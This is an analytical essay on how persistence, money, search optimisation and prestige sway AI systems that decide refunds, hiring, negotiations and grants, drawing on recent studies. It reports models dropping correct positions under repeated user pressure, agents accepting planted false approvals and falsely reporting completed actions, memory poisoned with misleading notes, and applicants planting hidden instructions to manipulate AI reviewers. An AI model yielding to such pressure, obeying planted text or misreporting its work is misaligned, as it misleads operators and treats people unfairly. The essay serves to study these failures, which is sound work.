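An agent with a memory can carry a mistake from one case to the next. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a store of accurate and misleading notes on seven areas, including customer service. Each model then answered three rounds of related questions, and the software added every answer to the store.

In one customer-service case, an agent that had read about past small refunds was asked how to spend less time on minor disputes. It proposed approving every claim under 15 to 20 yuan without investigation. In another case, a customer was making no progress with a company's support staff, and the agent recommended posting a detailed public complaint on social media instead of following the normal procedure. Agents can therefore give in to lobbying and also encourage people to lobby other organisations.

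Memory can also hurt people who ask often. In a third case, the agent drew on forum posts about dishonest customers and wrote a rule to automatically decline certain refund requests from anyone who returned more than 15% of their purchases.

In the question-and-answer cases, the models made the targeted mistake in 76% of first-round answers on average. Without user feedback, the rate was still about 75% in the third round. When a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers, the rate rose from 76% to 86%. A customer who thanks an agent for an exception and complains about a correct refusal gives the same kind of feedback.

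A warning in the system prompt lowered the third-round error rate under biased feedback from 86% to 70%. Adding tools that let the model correct its stored notes and search the web lowered it to 50%. An operator should expect much lower rates in ordinary use, because the researchers filled the memory with misleading notes and wrote questions likely to cause these mistakes. But the notes clearly increased errors, since Gemini 2.5 Pro erred in 27% of first-round answers without them and 67% with them.

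### How often do models give way?

Parikh measured repeated pressure more directly, on 60 models from 13 companies. In each of nine scenes, a simulated user made a demand and then restated it three times, whatever the model answered. One user insisted that 5 × 9 is 54, another wanted a doctor's note for a sick day they had not taken, and a third wanted encouragement to quit work and trade shares. Parikh decided in advance what position the model should keep and counted it as giving way if any reply abandoned that position.

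Models gave in during 22% of conversations in the first three scenes and 34% in six later scenes. The table shows the rates for four of the companies.

| Company | First three scenes | Six later scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8% | 7% |
| Google | 25% | 44% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 38% |
| Meta | 38% | 58% |

These averages include models up to three years old, and newer models gave way less often. All nine OpenAI models from 2026 gave way in the same later scene, in which a student in the last semester of nursing school plans to drop out and run an online shop. Seven of the nine gave way in no other scene. The models warned the student twice, but when the student asked them to be happy, they apologised for dwelling on the risks. Many people would think this was kind, and it cost nobody any money.

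When models wrote the false doctor's note, they did so in their first reply 94% of the time, but in the share-trading scene they never gave way before the third reply. Persistence seems to have helped more with getting approval than with getting a forbidden document. A refund is more like the document, so these results give little reason to think that a sixth request will succeed if the first failed. Repeating a whole conversation also produced the same result about 90% of the time, far more consistently than in the ambiguous refund cases.

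An AI model that resists pressure over one request may still give in to another. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested 19 models with simulated emergency patients who pressed for particular treatments. The models agreed to a CT scan for a headache in 44% of conversations, antibiotics for sinusitis in 38% and opioids for back pain in 27%. GPT-5 never agreed to the antibiotics or the opioids but agreed to the scan 52% of the time. A customer service agent that never gives in to demands for cash refunds might likewise give in to demands for store credit.

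### Pushback also corrects mistakes

An agent that never changed its mind would be immune to pressure but would never correct an error. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both effects. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and a simulated user then said the answer seemed wrong and asked whether the model was sure. The user gave no reason and sent the same message whether the answer was right or wrong.

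The result depended on how much the model could write before giving a final answer. Short replies were limited to 96 tokens and long ones to 1,024.

| Model and reply | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, short | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, long | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, short | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
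| Qwen3-8B, long | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |

With room to reason, both models corrected over 40% of their mistakes, though nobody had told them anything new. Lee expresses the net change in accuracy as:

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

Pushback raises accuracy when a, the share of answers that were right at first, is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k is the share of right answers that it abandons. This threshold is 76% for Qwen3-4B with long replies. When more of the first answers are right, the model has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose.

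Suppose a refund agent refuses 1,000 requests, 950 of them correctly, and every customer objects without giving a reason. If the agent behaved like Qwen3-4B with long replies, it would correct about 22 of the 50 wrong refusals but overturn about 129 of the 950 right ones. Objections also do little to correct undeserved refunds, because customers rarely contest them.

Larger models may behave differently, and deciding refunds is not the same as answering multiple-choice questions. But the example shows why an operator can't judge an appeals process only by the mistakes it fixes.

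Making a model abandon fewer right answers can also make it correct fewer wrong ones. In a test that allowed no written reasoning, Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to stop it from abandoning right answers. The rate at which it did so fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee also tried a system prompt telling the model to keep its answer unless it had a reason to change, but neither rate changed measurably.

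Instructions to resist pressure can also make a model overcorrect. In *BeliefScope* (2026), such an instruction made the probability estimates of Gemma, an open model from Google, move less in the direction of the pressure on average, but total movement increased because some estimates moved in the opposite direction. A service agent that reacted this way would treat insistent customers worse than quiet ones with the same claim.

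### Did the new message add a relevant fact?

An agent should respond to a photograph of a cracked kettle but not to a sixth complaint about it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) calls the first kind of message evidence and the second kind pressure.

An operator could build an appeals process on this distinction:

1. When the agent refuses a request, it records the facts and the rule it relied on and gives them to the applicant.
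2. When the applicant writes again, the system checks whether the message adds a fact that bears on merit or identifies a mistake in the first decision.
3. If it does, the agent verifies the point and decides the case again, without seeing how often or how angrily the applicant has written.
4. If it doesn't, the decision stands, and the agent explains what evidence could change it.

The second step has to cover the agent's mistakes, because an applicant can be right without adding anything new. For example, the agent may have misread a delivery date in the order record. Some messages that look like repetition also contain new facts. "My parcel still hasn't arrived" is stronger evidence of a problem a week later than it was the first time, and ten residents who report the same broken street light give a city more evidence than one resident who reports it ten times.

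Agents need to verify petitioners' claims because petitioners can invent facts. In Project Vend, an employee with no evidence convinced Claudius that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the new chief executive. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar problem in a simulated company. In one task, a customer's comment on a support ticket claims that the company has already approved a 20% credit, but the staff's own records say that the customer isn't eligible. In a matching task, the staff did approve the credit, so an agent that refuses to confirm it also fails.

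Researchers tested 19 current models on 41 varied tasks. In 266 of 2,304 runs, the models accepted false information or followed instructions that the researchers had planted. They refused a legitimate request in only 7 runs, but just a few tasks tested for this. On the refund and order tasks, GPT-6 Astra broke no rules in 18 runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 broke at least one in 12 of 18. The violations included false reports of completed actions as well as improper promises, so these figures don't measure gullibility alone. Still, an agent should check a claimed approval against a record that the customer can't edit.

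An auditor can use the same distinction in a paired test. Two simulated customers receive the same refusal, then one repeats the demand and the other supplies a relevant fact. The auditor reports how often each gets the decision reversed. An agent that never reverses a refusal would always handle the first customer correctly but always fail the second.

Even a strict new-facts test would favour people who appeal over people who give up. Lee's results suggest that operators could partly fix this by having the agent reconsider every refusal before sending it, with enough room to reason. Everyone would then get the second look that only persistent customers get now. Lee tested challenges from users rather than a routine check, so an operator would first have to measure whether the check reverses more wrong refusals than right ones.

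## How does money help applicants who pay the operator nothing?

An operator that accepts no payments and ignores repeated requests can still favour people who spend money on the evidence its software uses. A student can pay for a course in test technique, a borrower can rearrange debts to raise a credit score, and a hotel can hire a firm to praise it on websites that chatbots read.

### A game in two steps

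Strategic classification is the study of scoring rules when the people being scored can change their data, at a cost, to get a better score. Researchers usually model it as a two-step game in which the operator publishes a rule, such as a pass mark, and each applicant then decides whether to change their data. Someone who would otherwise fail makes the cheapest change that lets them pass, if it costs no more than acceptance is worth to them.

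An operator that expects this can set a higher pass mark. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, asked what the higher mark costs people who deserved to pass anyway. Let x be an applicant's original data, x′ the changed data and c(x, x′) the cost of the change. The rule f gives 1 for acceptance, and y = 1 means that the applicant is qualified. An applicant's burden is the least they would have to spend to be accepted:

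b(x) = min c(x, x′), over every x′ with f(x′) = 1

The social burden is the expected burden of a qualified applicant:

B(f) = E[b(x) | y = 1]

If changes cost one group less (L) and another more (H), the social gap is the difference between their burdens:

G(f) = B_H(f) − B_L(f)

The burden includes people who can't or won't pay. A qualified applicant who sees the price and gives up is counted as if they had paid it in full.

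Milli and colleagues proved that if an operator starts with the pass mark that would be best without gaming, any change that makes its decisions more accurate once people game the system also raises the social burden. They assumed that looking better always costs more, that looking worse is free, and that changing the data does not change whether someone is qualified.

### One pass mark, two prices

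Suppose everyone with a true score of 60 or more is qualified, and the pass mark is 60. Two applicants score 66 and pass. The operator then raises the pass mark to 70 because it expects people to game the test. The first applicant can gain four points by taking an evening course for 200. The second would have to miss paid shifts to attend, so the same four points would cost them 400. Each will spend at most 300, so only the first applicant takes the course and passes, even though the second is just as qualified.

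If these two are typical of the qualified people in their groups, the social burden has risen from zero to 200 for one group and to 400 for the other, so the social gap has risen from zero to 200.

Milli and colleagues derived a simple formula for cases like this, where the qualified members of both groups have the same spread of scores and every change costs the second group κ times as much:

G = (κ − 1)B_L

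Here κ is 2 and B_L is 200, so the gap is 200. Raising the pass mark can't reduce B_L, so it can't reduce the gap and will usually widen it, even though the operator applies the same rule to everyone.

The gap can also widen when costs are equal, if qualified people in one group start with lower scores. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so these Black borrowers would have to raise their scores more to meet a higher threshold. The proof that the gap widens in this case needs a further condition on how costs grow, which a constant cost per point satisfies. The researchers assumed what it costs to raise a score, so the data show the difference in scores but not what borrowers spend.

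In the example, 70 is higher than the operator needs. If each point costs the first group 50 and the second group 100, then 300 buys six points for the first group and three for the second. This table shows the lowest true score that can reach each pass mark.

| Pass mark | Lowest true score that can pass, low-cost group | Lowest true score that can pass, high-cost group | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
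| 60 | 54 | 57 | Unqualified people from both groups pass |
| 63 | 57 | 60 | Unqualified people from the low-cost group pass |
| 64 | 58 | 61 | Unqualified low-cost people pass and qualified high-cost people fail |
| 66 | 60 | 63 | Qualified people from the high-cost group fail |
| 70 | 64 | 67 | Qualified people from both groups fail |

A mark below 63 or above 66 adds mistakes without preventing any others, so a sensible operator sets it between the two. But every mistake a mark in that range produces helps the low-cost group or hurts the high-cost group. Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, proved that this holds generally when one rule has to cover both groups. They assumed that the operator knows everyone's costs and the true standard for each group, that applicants respond in their own best interest, and that the high-cost group's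 true standard is no higher than the low-cost group's. An operator with worse information could make other mistakes.

### When a subsidy leaves both groups worse off

The obvious remedy is to subsidize the high-cost group. Suppose the operator has set the mark at 63 because it would rather admit some unqualified people than reject qualified ones. If it then offers to pay half of the high-cost group's expenses, a point costs everyone 50, and the operator can raise the mark to 66 and make no mistakes.

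Applicants do worse under the subsidy, and nobody in either group gains. In the high-cost group, someone with a true score of 62 used to buy one point for 100 and now has to buy four for 200. Someone with a score of 64 used to pass without spending anything and now pays 100. In the low-cost group, a qualified applicant with a score of 60 pays 300 instead of 150, and the unqualified people who used to get in no longer can. The operator is better off if it values the extra accuracy more than the cost of the subsidy.

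Hu and colleagues give an example in which scores run from 0 to 1 and are spread evenly in both groups. The operator does best by paying about 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raising the pass mark from 0.398 to 0.546. Under their cost formula, a member of that group with a true score of 0.35 would then spend about 99% of what acceptance is worth, up from 47% before the subsidy. Some qualified members of the group now fail, although all of them passed before.

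The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that subsidies usually do harm. The harm comes from the higher pass mark, and Hu and colleagues note that an operator can prevent it by leaving the rule unchanged when introducing the subsidy. If the mark in the example had been 66 all along, the same subsidy would have let in qualified people from the high-cost group who had been failing, without hurting any other applicant.

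Accepting the same share of each group doesn't necessarily close the gap either. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022) shows that the rejected members of a disadvantaged group may be further below the pass mark, so they would have to spend more to reach it. Limiting the difference in burdens directly reduced the disadvantaged group's costs in tests on credit and income data. In the credit test, this required separate thresholds for Black and white borrowers. Hu and colleagues point out that operators can rarely set different rules for different groups, especially where the law protects the characteristic that defines them.

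### Gaming and real improvement

The results so far assume that spending raises an applicant's score but leaves their merit unchanged. That is a fair assumption for a course that teaches students how to guess on multiple-choice questions. But a course that teaches them mathematics raises both, so a university that wants good mathematicians is right to admit the student who has learned more.

Milli and colleagues accept that a heavy burden may be justified if the rule leads unqualified people to become qualified. Operators should therefore prefer evidence that is hard to improve without improving the underlying facts. But real improvement can also cost money. A student who can't afford mathematics lessons will lose to one who can, even though the operator makes no mistake by its own standard. Hu and colleagues warn that these cases may be even more troubling, because the advantage looks deserved.

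The models also assume that applicants know the rule and respond to it well. Few people do, and Milli and colleagues consider this a strong assumption. Someone who can pay a specialist to work out the rule has an advantage that the cost of each point doesn't measure.

### Paying to appear in a chatbot's answers

Companies now pay specialists to work out what makes chatbots mention a product, a service called generative engine optimisation (GEO). The specialists work on the web pages that a chatbot reads before it answers, so the chatbot's operator earns nothing. *GEO Services Cost* (Moraru, 2026), an article on a public relations industry site, puts agency fees at $10,000 to more than $50,000 a month. Even at the lowest fee, a year of GEO would cost $120,000, which few independent hotels could afford.

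*GEOHunter* (2026) traced one paid network that publishes promotional articles on three Chinese platforms where anyone can post. The researchers linked 1,985 accounts to the network and inferred that they had made 466,357 promotional placements. They also examined the sources cited by nine AI search services from China and the United States. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages they could retrieve came from this one network, depending on how strictly they attributed pages to it. A citation doesn't prove the service recommended the client's product.

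Sellers can greatly influence an AI agent's recommendations through the pages it reads. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 ways of rewriting sellers' pages on 600 recommendation cases. The most effective one raised the rate at which agents recommended flawed products by 83.2 percentage points. That figure applies when the agent already has the page and is writing its recommendation.

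Getting a chatbot to find the page is harder. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) compared pages within the same websites and found that a page's own properties explained only 2.8% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited it, compared with 32% for whether ChatGPT's search retrieved it. Pages did better when their titles and paragraphs matched the questions people ask. FAQs, summary boxes and faster loading seemed to help only in comparisons between websites, perhaps because well-run sites have these features and also get cited for other reasons. A client who pays for these features may therefore gain little.

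Established brands have an advantage that a new competitor can't buy quickly. In controlled experiments by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT ranked products with identical facts differently when their brand names were changed. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that the same page ranked 0.44 positions higher with its real brand and product names than with an invented brand. On a page for an invented product, replacing the real brand with another real one lowered the page by only about a tenth of a position, whether the substitute was more or less popular. AI search therefore seems to favour known brands over unknown ones, but this experiment gives little sign that the most famous brands gain further. Companies may have paid for some of their br ​ands' recognition through past advertising.

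### AI screeners and AI-written applications

Many job applicants use an LLM to write their applications, and many employers use one to screen them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether the screeners favour AI-written text. The study used 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs became common. Each LLM tested wrote a new summary paragraph for each résumé from the rest of the document, then compared it with the original summary and chose the one it rated stronger. Both summaries described the same person, so the test compared the writing rather than the applicants.

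The five larger models were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summary than the human one, after adjusting for measurable differences in writing quality. The gap was 82 points for GPT-4o, which means it would choose its own summary about 91 times out of 100. Three of the models were also compared with human judges, and they consistently chose their own summaries even when the judges thought the human version was better.

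Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each round, five human-written and five AI-written résumés competed for four interviews. The AI-written ones were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Real applicant pools would contain different candidates rather than two versions of each candidate's résumé, so differences in experience could reduce the effect.

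The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they told the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. In the other, they took a majority vote of the screener and two small models that had little preference for their own text. The table shows the remaining preference in percentage points.

| Screener | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
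| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

Voting worked better, but an employer should check that it still picks good candidates, because two weak models can outvote a strong one when the strong one is right as well as when it is biased.

These screeners are old now, and most employers see more than a summary paragraph. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on cover letters. Eleven models wrote letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored them, making 414,000 evaluations in total. When the screeners saw only the letter, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most favoured writer, scored 0.45 points above the average letter on a ten-point scale. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points.

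Small differences in score can still decide who gets an interview. In the worst case, the 25 stronger candidates for a job used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that can run on a laptop, and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. On average, 1.8 of the stronger candidates lost their places because of the difference in models. About two more would have lost their places even if everyone had used the same model.

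Pagan and colleagues see this as a disadvantage for poorer applicants, who they assume have to use free models on their own computers. Their results support the claim that using those models is a disadvantage, but not the assumption that poorer applicants have to use them. Someone without money can use a free chatbot that runs on a company's servers. Newer models also didn't always write more successful letters. GPT-4o mini did much better than its successor, GPT-5 mini, when screeners saw only the letter, and slightly worse when they also saw the CV. The screeners mainly rewarded letters that closely matched the job advertisement, and any applicant can learn to write such a letter.

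Polished writing does not always help an applicant. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that AI-polished prose was among the resume changes that made screening least stable when the candidate's competence stayed the same.

Cheap AI writing may reduce the advantage of people who could afford a professional writer, but it also makes good writing less useful as evidence of ability. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com, in which Galdin and Silbert found that widespread AI use led clients to hire high-ability workers 19% less often.

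### Stronger agents get better deals

Money can also buy a better negotiator. In December 2025, Anthropic had 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, sell their belongings to each other through AI agents. It published the results as *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent then negotiated for them without further instructions.

Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods, though only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

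People with Opus each completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, differences of roughly 12% to 13% of the average price of about $20. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price effects are less certain than the effect on the number of deals, because agents chose which deals to make and Opus may have found better opportunities.

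The employees with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, employees rated Opus deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to prices or sales, so people with Haiku probably couldn't have made up for the weaker model with tougher instructions.

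The participants were colleagues trading cheap goods, and none of them paid for their agent. In an ordinary market, stronger models usually cost more, so people who can afford them would tend to get better deals. Much more money could also be at stake, as in negotiations over rent or salaries.

A customer could also send a strong agent to argue with a shop's refund agent. Project Deal didn't test this, and a strong agent might gain less there than in haggling over a used bicycle, which has no correct price, because a refund depends on facts such as whether a kettle arrived cracked.

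## Does AI scoring of grant applications favour well-resourced applicants?

Research funders base their decisions largely on written proposals. A university can spend money on these proposals by hiring a grant writer or giving its researchers time to write. It may also have a famous name that impresses reviewers. Either could raise an AI's score, but researchers have measured the effect of the name much better than that of the spending.

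Funding agencies in China, Russia, Canada and Norway use AI to choose reviewers rather than to judge proposals, according to *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024). The US National Institutes of Health and the Australian Research Council forbid their reviewers to use generative AI for assessments. The la Caixa Foundation, a large Spanish charity, uses AI to help reject proposals before peer review.

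### How la Caixa drops weak proposals

La Caixa's health research programme receives 500 to 700 proposals a year and funds roughly one in twenty. In 2023 the screening worked like this:

1. Three small language models each read the proposal and put it in a bottom, middle or top class. They had learned these classes from past proposals and the scores that reviewers gave them. The bottom class covered scores below 5.54 on a scale that ends at 8.
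2. If all three models chose the bottom class, the software flagged the proposal. Every other proposal went straight to peer review.
3. Two experts who had served on the programme's selection committees looked at each flagged proposal, knowing that the models had flagged it.
4. If either expert had a reasonable doubt, the proposal went to peer review after all. The foundation dropped it only if both experts agreed with the models.

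In 2022 the foundation tried this screening alongside its normal competition, without acting on the results. The models flagged 116 of 546 proposals for rejection and experts chose to keep 30 of them, so the process would have dropped 86. One of those 86 won a grant in the normal competition. Dropping 86 proposals at random would probably have removed four or five winners, so the screening seems to do much better than chance.

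The winner that the screening process would have rejected was unlike the projects that usually succeed, and reviewers had disagreed about it. The experts also wanted to reject another eventual winner, which the models had not flagged and the foundation had included as a check. Human checking therefore doesn't reliably protect unusual ideas.

When the foundation used the system for actual decisions in 2023, the models flagged 98 of 493 proposals. Experts reinstated 35 of these, and the foundation dropped the other 63. Nobody knows whether any of the 63 would have won funding. If each would have needed three full reviews, the screening avoided 189 full reviews but required 196 quick checks. Many of the experts in the 2022 trial had doubted that the exercise was worthwhile.

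The models aren't given the names of applicants or their organisations, so they can't reward a famous name directly. They could still favour rich institutions, whose applications may describe better equipment or resemble those of past winners. Before the trial, the foundation checked its reviewers' past decisions for bias, for example by gender and geography, and found none that was systematic, but neither gender nor geography measures how much money an institution has.

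The foundation also planned to treat dropped proposals as examples of weak ones when it retrained the models each year. A wrongly dropped proposal would then make the models more likely to repeat the mistake.

La Caixa Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) still includes a check of each proposal's content before peer review. Researchers whose proposals fail it can't lead a proposal in the next call. If the models still screen proposals first, a mistake that both experts miss could shut a researcher out of two calls.

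### How closely do LLM scores match expert scores?

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs on 2,267 applications from 2023 competitions at two UK public funders, one for social science and one for engineering and physical science. Applications are confidential, so all six models had to be small enough to run inside a secure system.

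The models' scores were higher and varied less than the reviewers' scores, so the researchers compared rankings rather than scores. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. This table shows the average correlations for the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, which scored each proposal ten times with varied instructions.

| Comparison | Initial reviewers | Funding panel members |
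|---|---|---|
| Gemma and the average human score | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Gemma and one person's score | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One person's score and another's | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The reviewers barely agreed with each other, which limits how well any scorer can appear to do. Imagine a perfect scorer that always gave the judgement the reviewers would share if their individual errors cancelled out. If those errors are independent, a standard formula from test theory puts its correlation with one reviewer at the square root of the reviewers' correlation with each other:

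√0.242 ≈ 0.49

Even a perfect scorer would therefore correlate only moderately with one reviewer's scores. By the same formula, Gemma's correlation with the shared judgement is about 0.186 ÷ 0.492 ≈ 0.38, compared with 0.49 for a single reviewer. Gemma's scores are thus a somewhat worse guide to the shared judgement than another reviewer's would be, although Gemma was given only two sections of each application and the reviewers had all of it.

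Panel members agreed with each other more, perhaps partly because they had all read the reviewers' scores before giving their own. Gemma's choice between two proposals would match the reviewers' average preference 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) compared scores from six LLMs with experts' scores for 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The average correlation was 0.22, and the best result was 0.33. For the 26 applications scored by two expert panels, the panels' scores had a correlation of 0.62, though with so few cases the plausible range is 0.32 to 0.81.

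The LLMs did about as well with only the title and summary as with the full proposal. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are guesses based on patterns in the text rather than real evaluations. If so, an applicant who wants a high AI score might do best to spend time on the summary.

Neither study tested whether richer applicants got higher scores, and an LLM's agreement with experts doesn't show whether it favours them. Wennerås and Wold's 1997 study of the same Swedish applications found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. An LLM that matched those scores perfectly would have reproduced the bias. Similarly, if reviewers overrate applicants from wealthy universities, a model trained to match their scores will too.

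### Do famous universities get higher scores?

Two audits first posted in September 2025 tested whether LLM reviewers favour prestigious institutions. Their paired tests changed only the details about the author, and used research papers rather than grant proposals.

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini assess ten papers from a leading scientific journal in the roles of editor and reviewer. They presented each paper with every combination of 40 invented author names and four real universities. The universities were Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities in the same states. They asked each of five questions 50 times per combination, which produced about 400,000 responses.

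Affiliation with one of the less prestigious universities lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by about 0.6%, which is less than one point on a score of 80. The reviewer recommended rejecting 7.2% of papers from these universities and 6.7% from the prestigious ones, but the researchers tested so many effects that this difference could easily be chance. The evidence for a combined effect of gender and prestige is stronger. The gap in rejection rates between women and men was 1.6 percentage points less favourable to women at the less prestigious universities than at the prestigious ones.

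In the paper, the model's rejection rate fell by 1.7 points, about a quarter of the average rate, when the model was given the author's identity. This doesn't measure the effect of prestige, because it compares papers with any name and university to papers with none.

These papers were good enough for a top journal and unlikely to be rejected. A one-point difference would matter more for proposals close to the funding cutoff.

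*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) used papers of more varied quality, taking 252 submissions to a machine learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. The study paired each paper with eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones, and had nine LLMs rate it. The table shows how often the same accepted paper got a higher rating with one kind of university than with the other.

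| Model | Higher with a highly ranked university | Higher with a lower-ranked one | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

Ratings usually stayed the same, but when they differed, the highly ranked university did better with all nine models. This sometimes changed the decision. QwQ 32B turned 7.9% of accepted papers into rejections when they came from a lower-ranked university, compared with 3.2% when they came from a highly ranked one.

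Some of this effect may come from country rather than prestige. The lower-ranked group included the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, and the researchers matched the authors' names to each university's country. Howell and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing universities within the same state, which may be one reason they found small effects.

Publication record had a larger effect. When the author's profile listed 100 papers in top venues instead of none, the models rated the same paper higher in at least 20% to 50% of comparisons and rarely rated it lower.

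Prestige is only a proxy for resources, and neither audit shows that money itself raised scores. A famous university usually has more money than an obscure one, but it also has a reputation that a newly rich university could not quickly buy. Some reviews did link affiliation to resources directly. In one, Gemini wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints".

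That remark may be relevant to a grant application, though not to a finished paper, because the applicant still has to do the work and will need equipment and skilled colleagues. The UK funders' criteria include both. A funder can reasonably count a good laboratory in an applicant's favour, but a model counts it twice if it also rates the research idea more highly because of where the laboratory is.

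All the models in these audits are now old, and nobody seems to have published a retest on current ones. The effect went in the same direction in all ten studies of individual models, counting GPT-4o mini twice, but its size varied so much that we can infer little about how a new model would behave.

### Better drafts and more of them

There is even less evidence on whether AI scorers favour applicants who use paid grant writers. A direct test would give an AI scorer the same research plan with and without professional editing, but nobody seems to have published one. In hiring, AI screeners preferred summaries written by AI, so a cheap chatbot may now help an application as much as an expensive consultant.

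Funders are receiving more applications. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon collected figures from 12 funders in six countries through the Research on Research Institute (RoRI). Applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* The increase ranged from 14% for one British fellowship to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

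The applications also seem to be better written. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that only 5% fell below the quality threshold in 2025, down from 20% in 2018. Rees and Wilsdon think AI caused much of the growth in applications but say nobody can prove this yet. Budgets also affect success rates. At the UK's main public funder, applications rose by more than 80% over seven years while the number of grants halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Together, these changes cut an average application's chance of success by over 70%.

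Because reviewers disagree so much, applicants can improve their chances of winning a grant by submitting more proposals. If each proposal has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who submits six has a 26% chance of winning at least one grant, and someone who submits 40 has an 87% chance. Writing 40 proposals used to require a large staff, but a researcher with a good AI agent may now be able to do it alone. That would weaken one advantage of rich institutions, but it would also reward anyone willing to submit proposals in bulk.

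Rees and Wilsdon suggest that funders rely less on the written proposal and more on the records of applicants and their teams, and use AI to compare them. This would make polished text less valuable, but it would give more weight to publications, which are easier to produce with money and staff and which already influenced the LLM reviewers too much. Rees and Wilsdon themselves warn against concentrating grants on people who have already succeeded and against bias towards established institutions.

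Applicants can also try to manipulate an AI reviewer by planting text in the proposal that is meant only for the AI. This can work because an LLM may follow instructions in the proposal in addition to the funder's. Planting text costs almost nothing, so it favours dishonest applicants rather than rich ones.

The harm planted text can do depends on what the AI decides. La Caixa's models only sort proposals into classes and don't follow written instructions, though Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that someone could craft a nonsensical proposal that the models fail to flag. Peer reviewers would then spend time reading it before rejecting it. If an LLM replaced one of the reviewers, a successful manipulation would count towards the final score.

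### Hiding names and institutions

Howell and colleagues recommend removing the author's identity before an LLM sees the text. They prefer this to telling the model to be fair, since earlier research found that such instructions have superficial or unstable effects. Removing identity is easier to enforce with software than with people, because the funder controls everything the model reads. Hiding names also has some support from a randomised trial of human reviewing at a leading economics journal, where it lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions.

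But deleting the name may not be enough. GPT-4o mini could identify who wrote six of the ten papers in the audit until the researchers altered the titles and abstracts. Its training data probably included earlier versions of the papers or news coverage of them. A new grant proposal is less likely to be in a model's training data, but applicants often describe their previous work, and a model with web access could look it up.

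A funder also needs to know whether the applicant can do the research. It could have the AI score the idea without identifying details, then have people check the team and equipment. If they checked only whether the resources were adequate, a laboratory with twice the necessary equipment would gain no advantage from the extra.

### Caps on applications

Since September 2025, NIH has accepted at most six applications per lead researcher in a calendar year, with exceptions for training and conference grants. It introduced the limit after some researchers used AI to submit more than 40 applications in one round (NIH, 2025). In the example above, a limit of six would reduce the most prolific applicant's chance of a grant from 87% to 26%.

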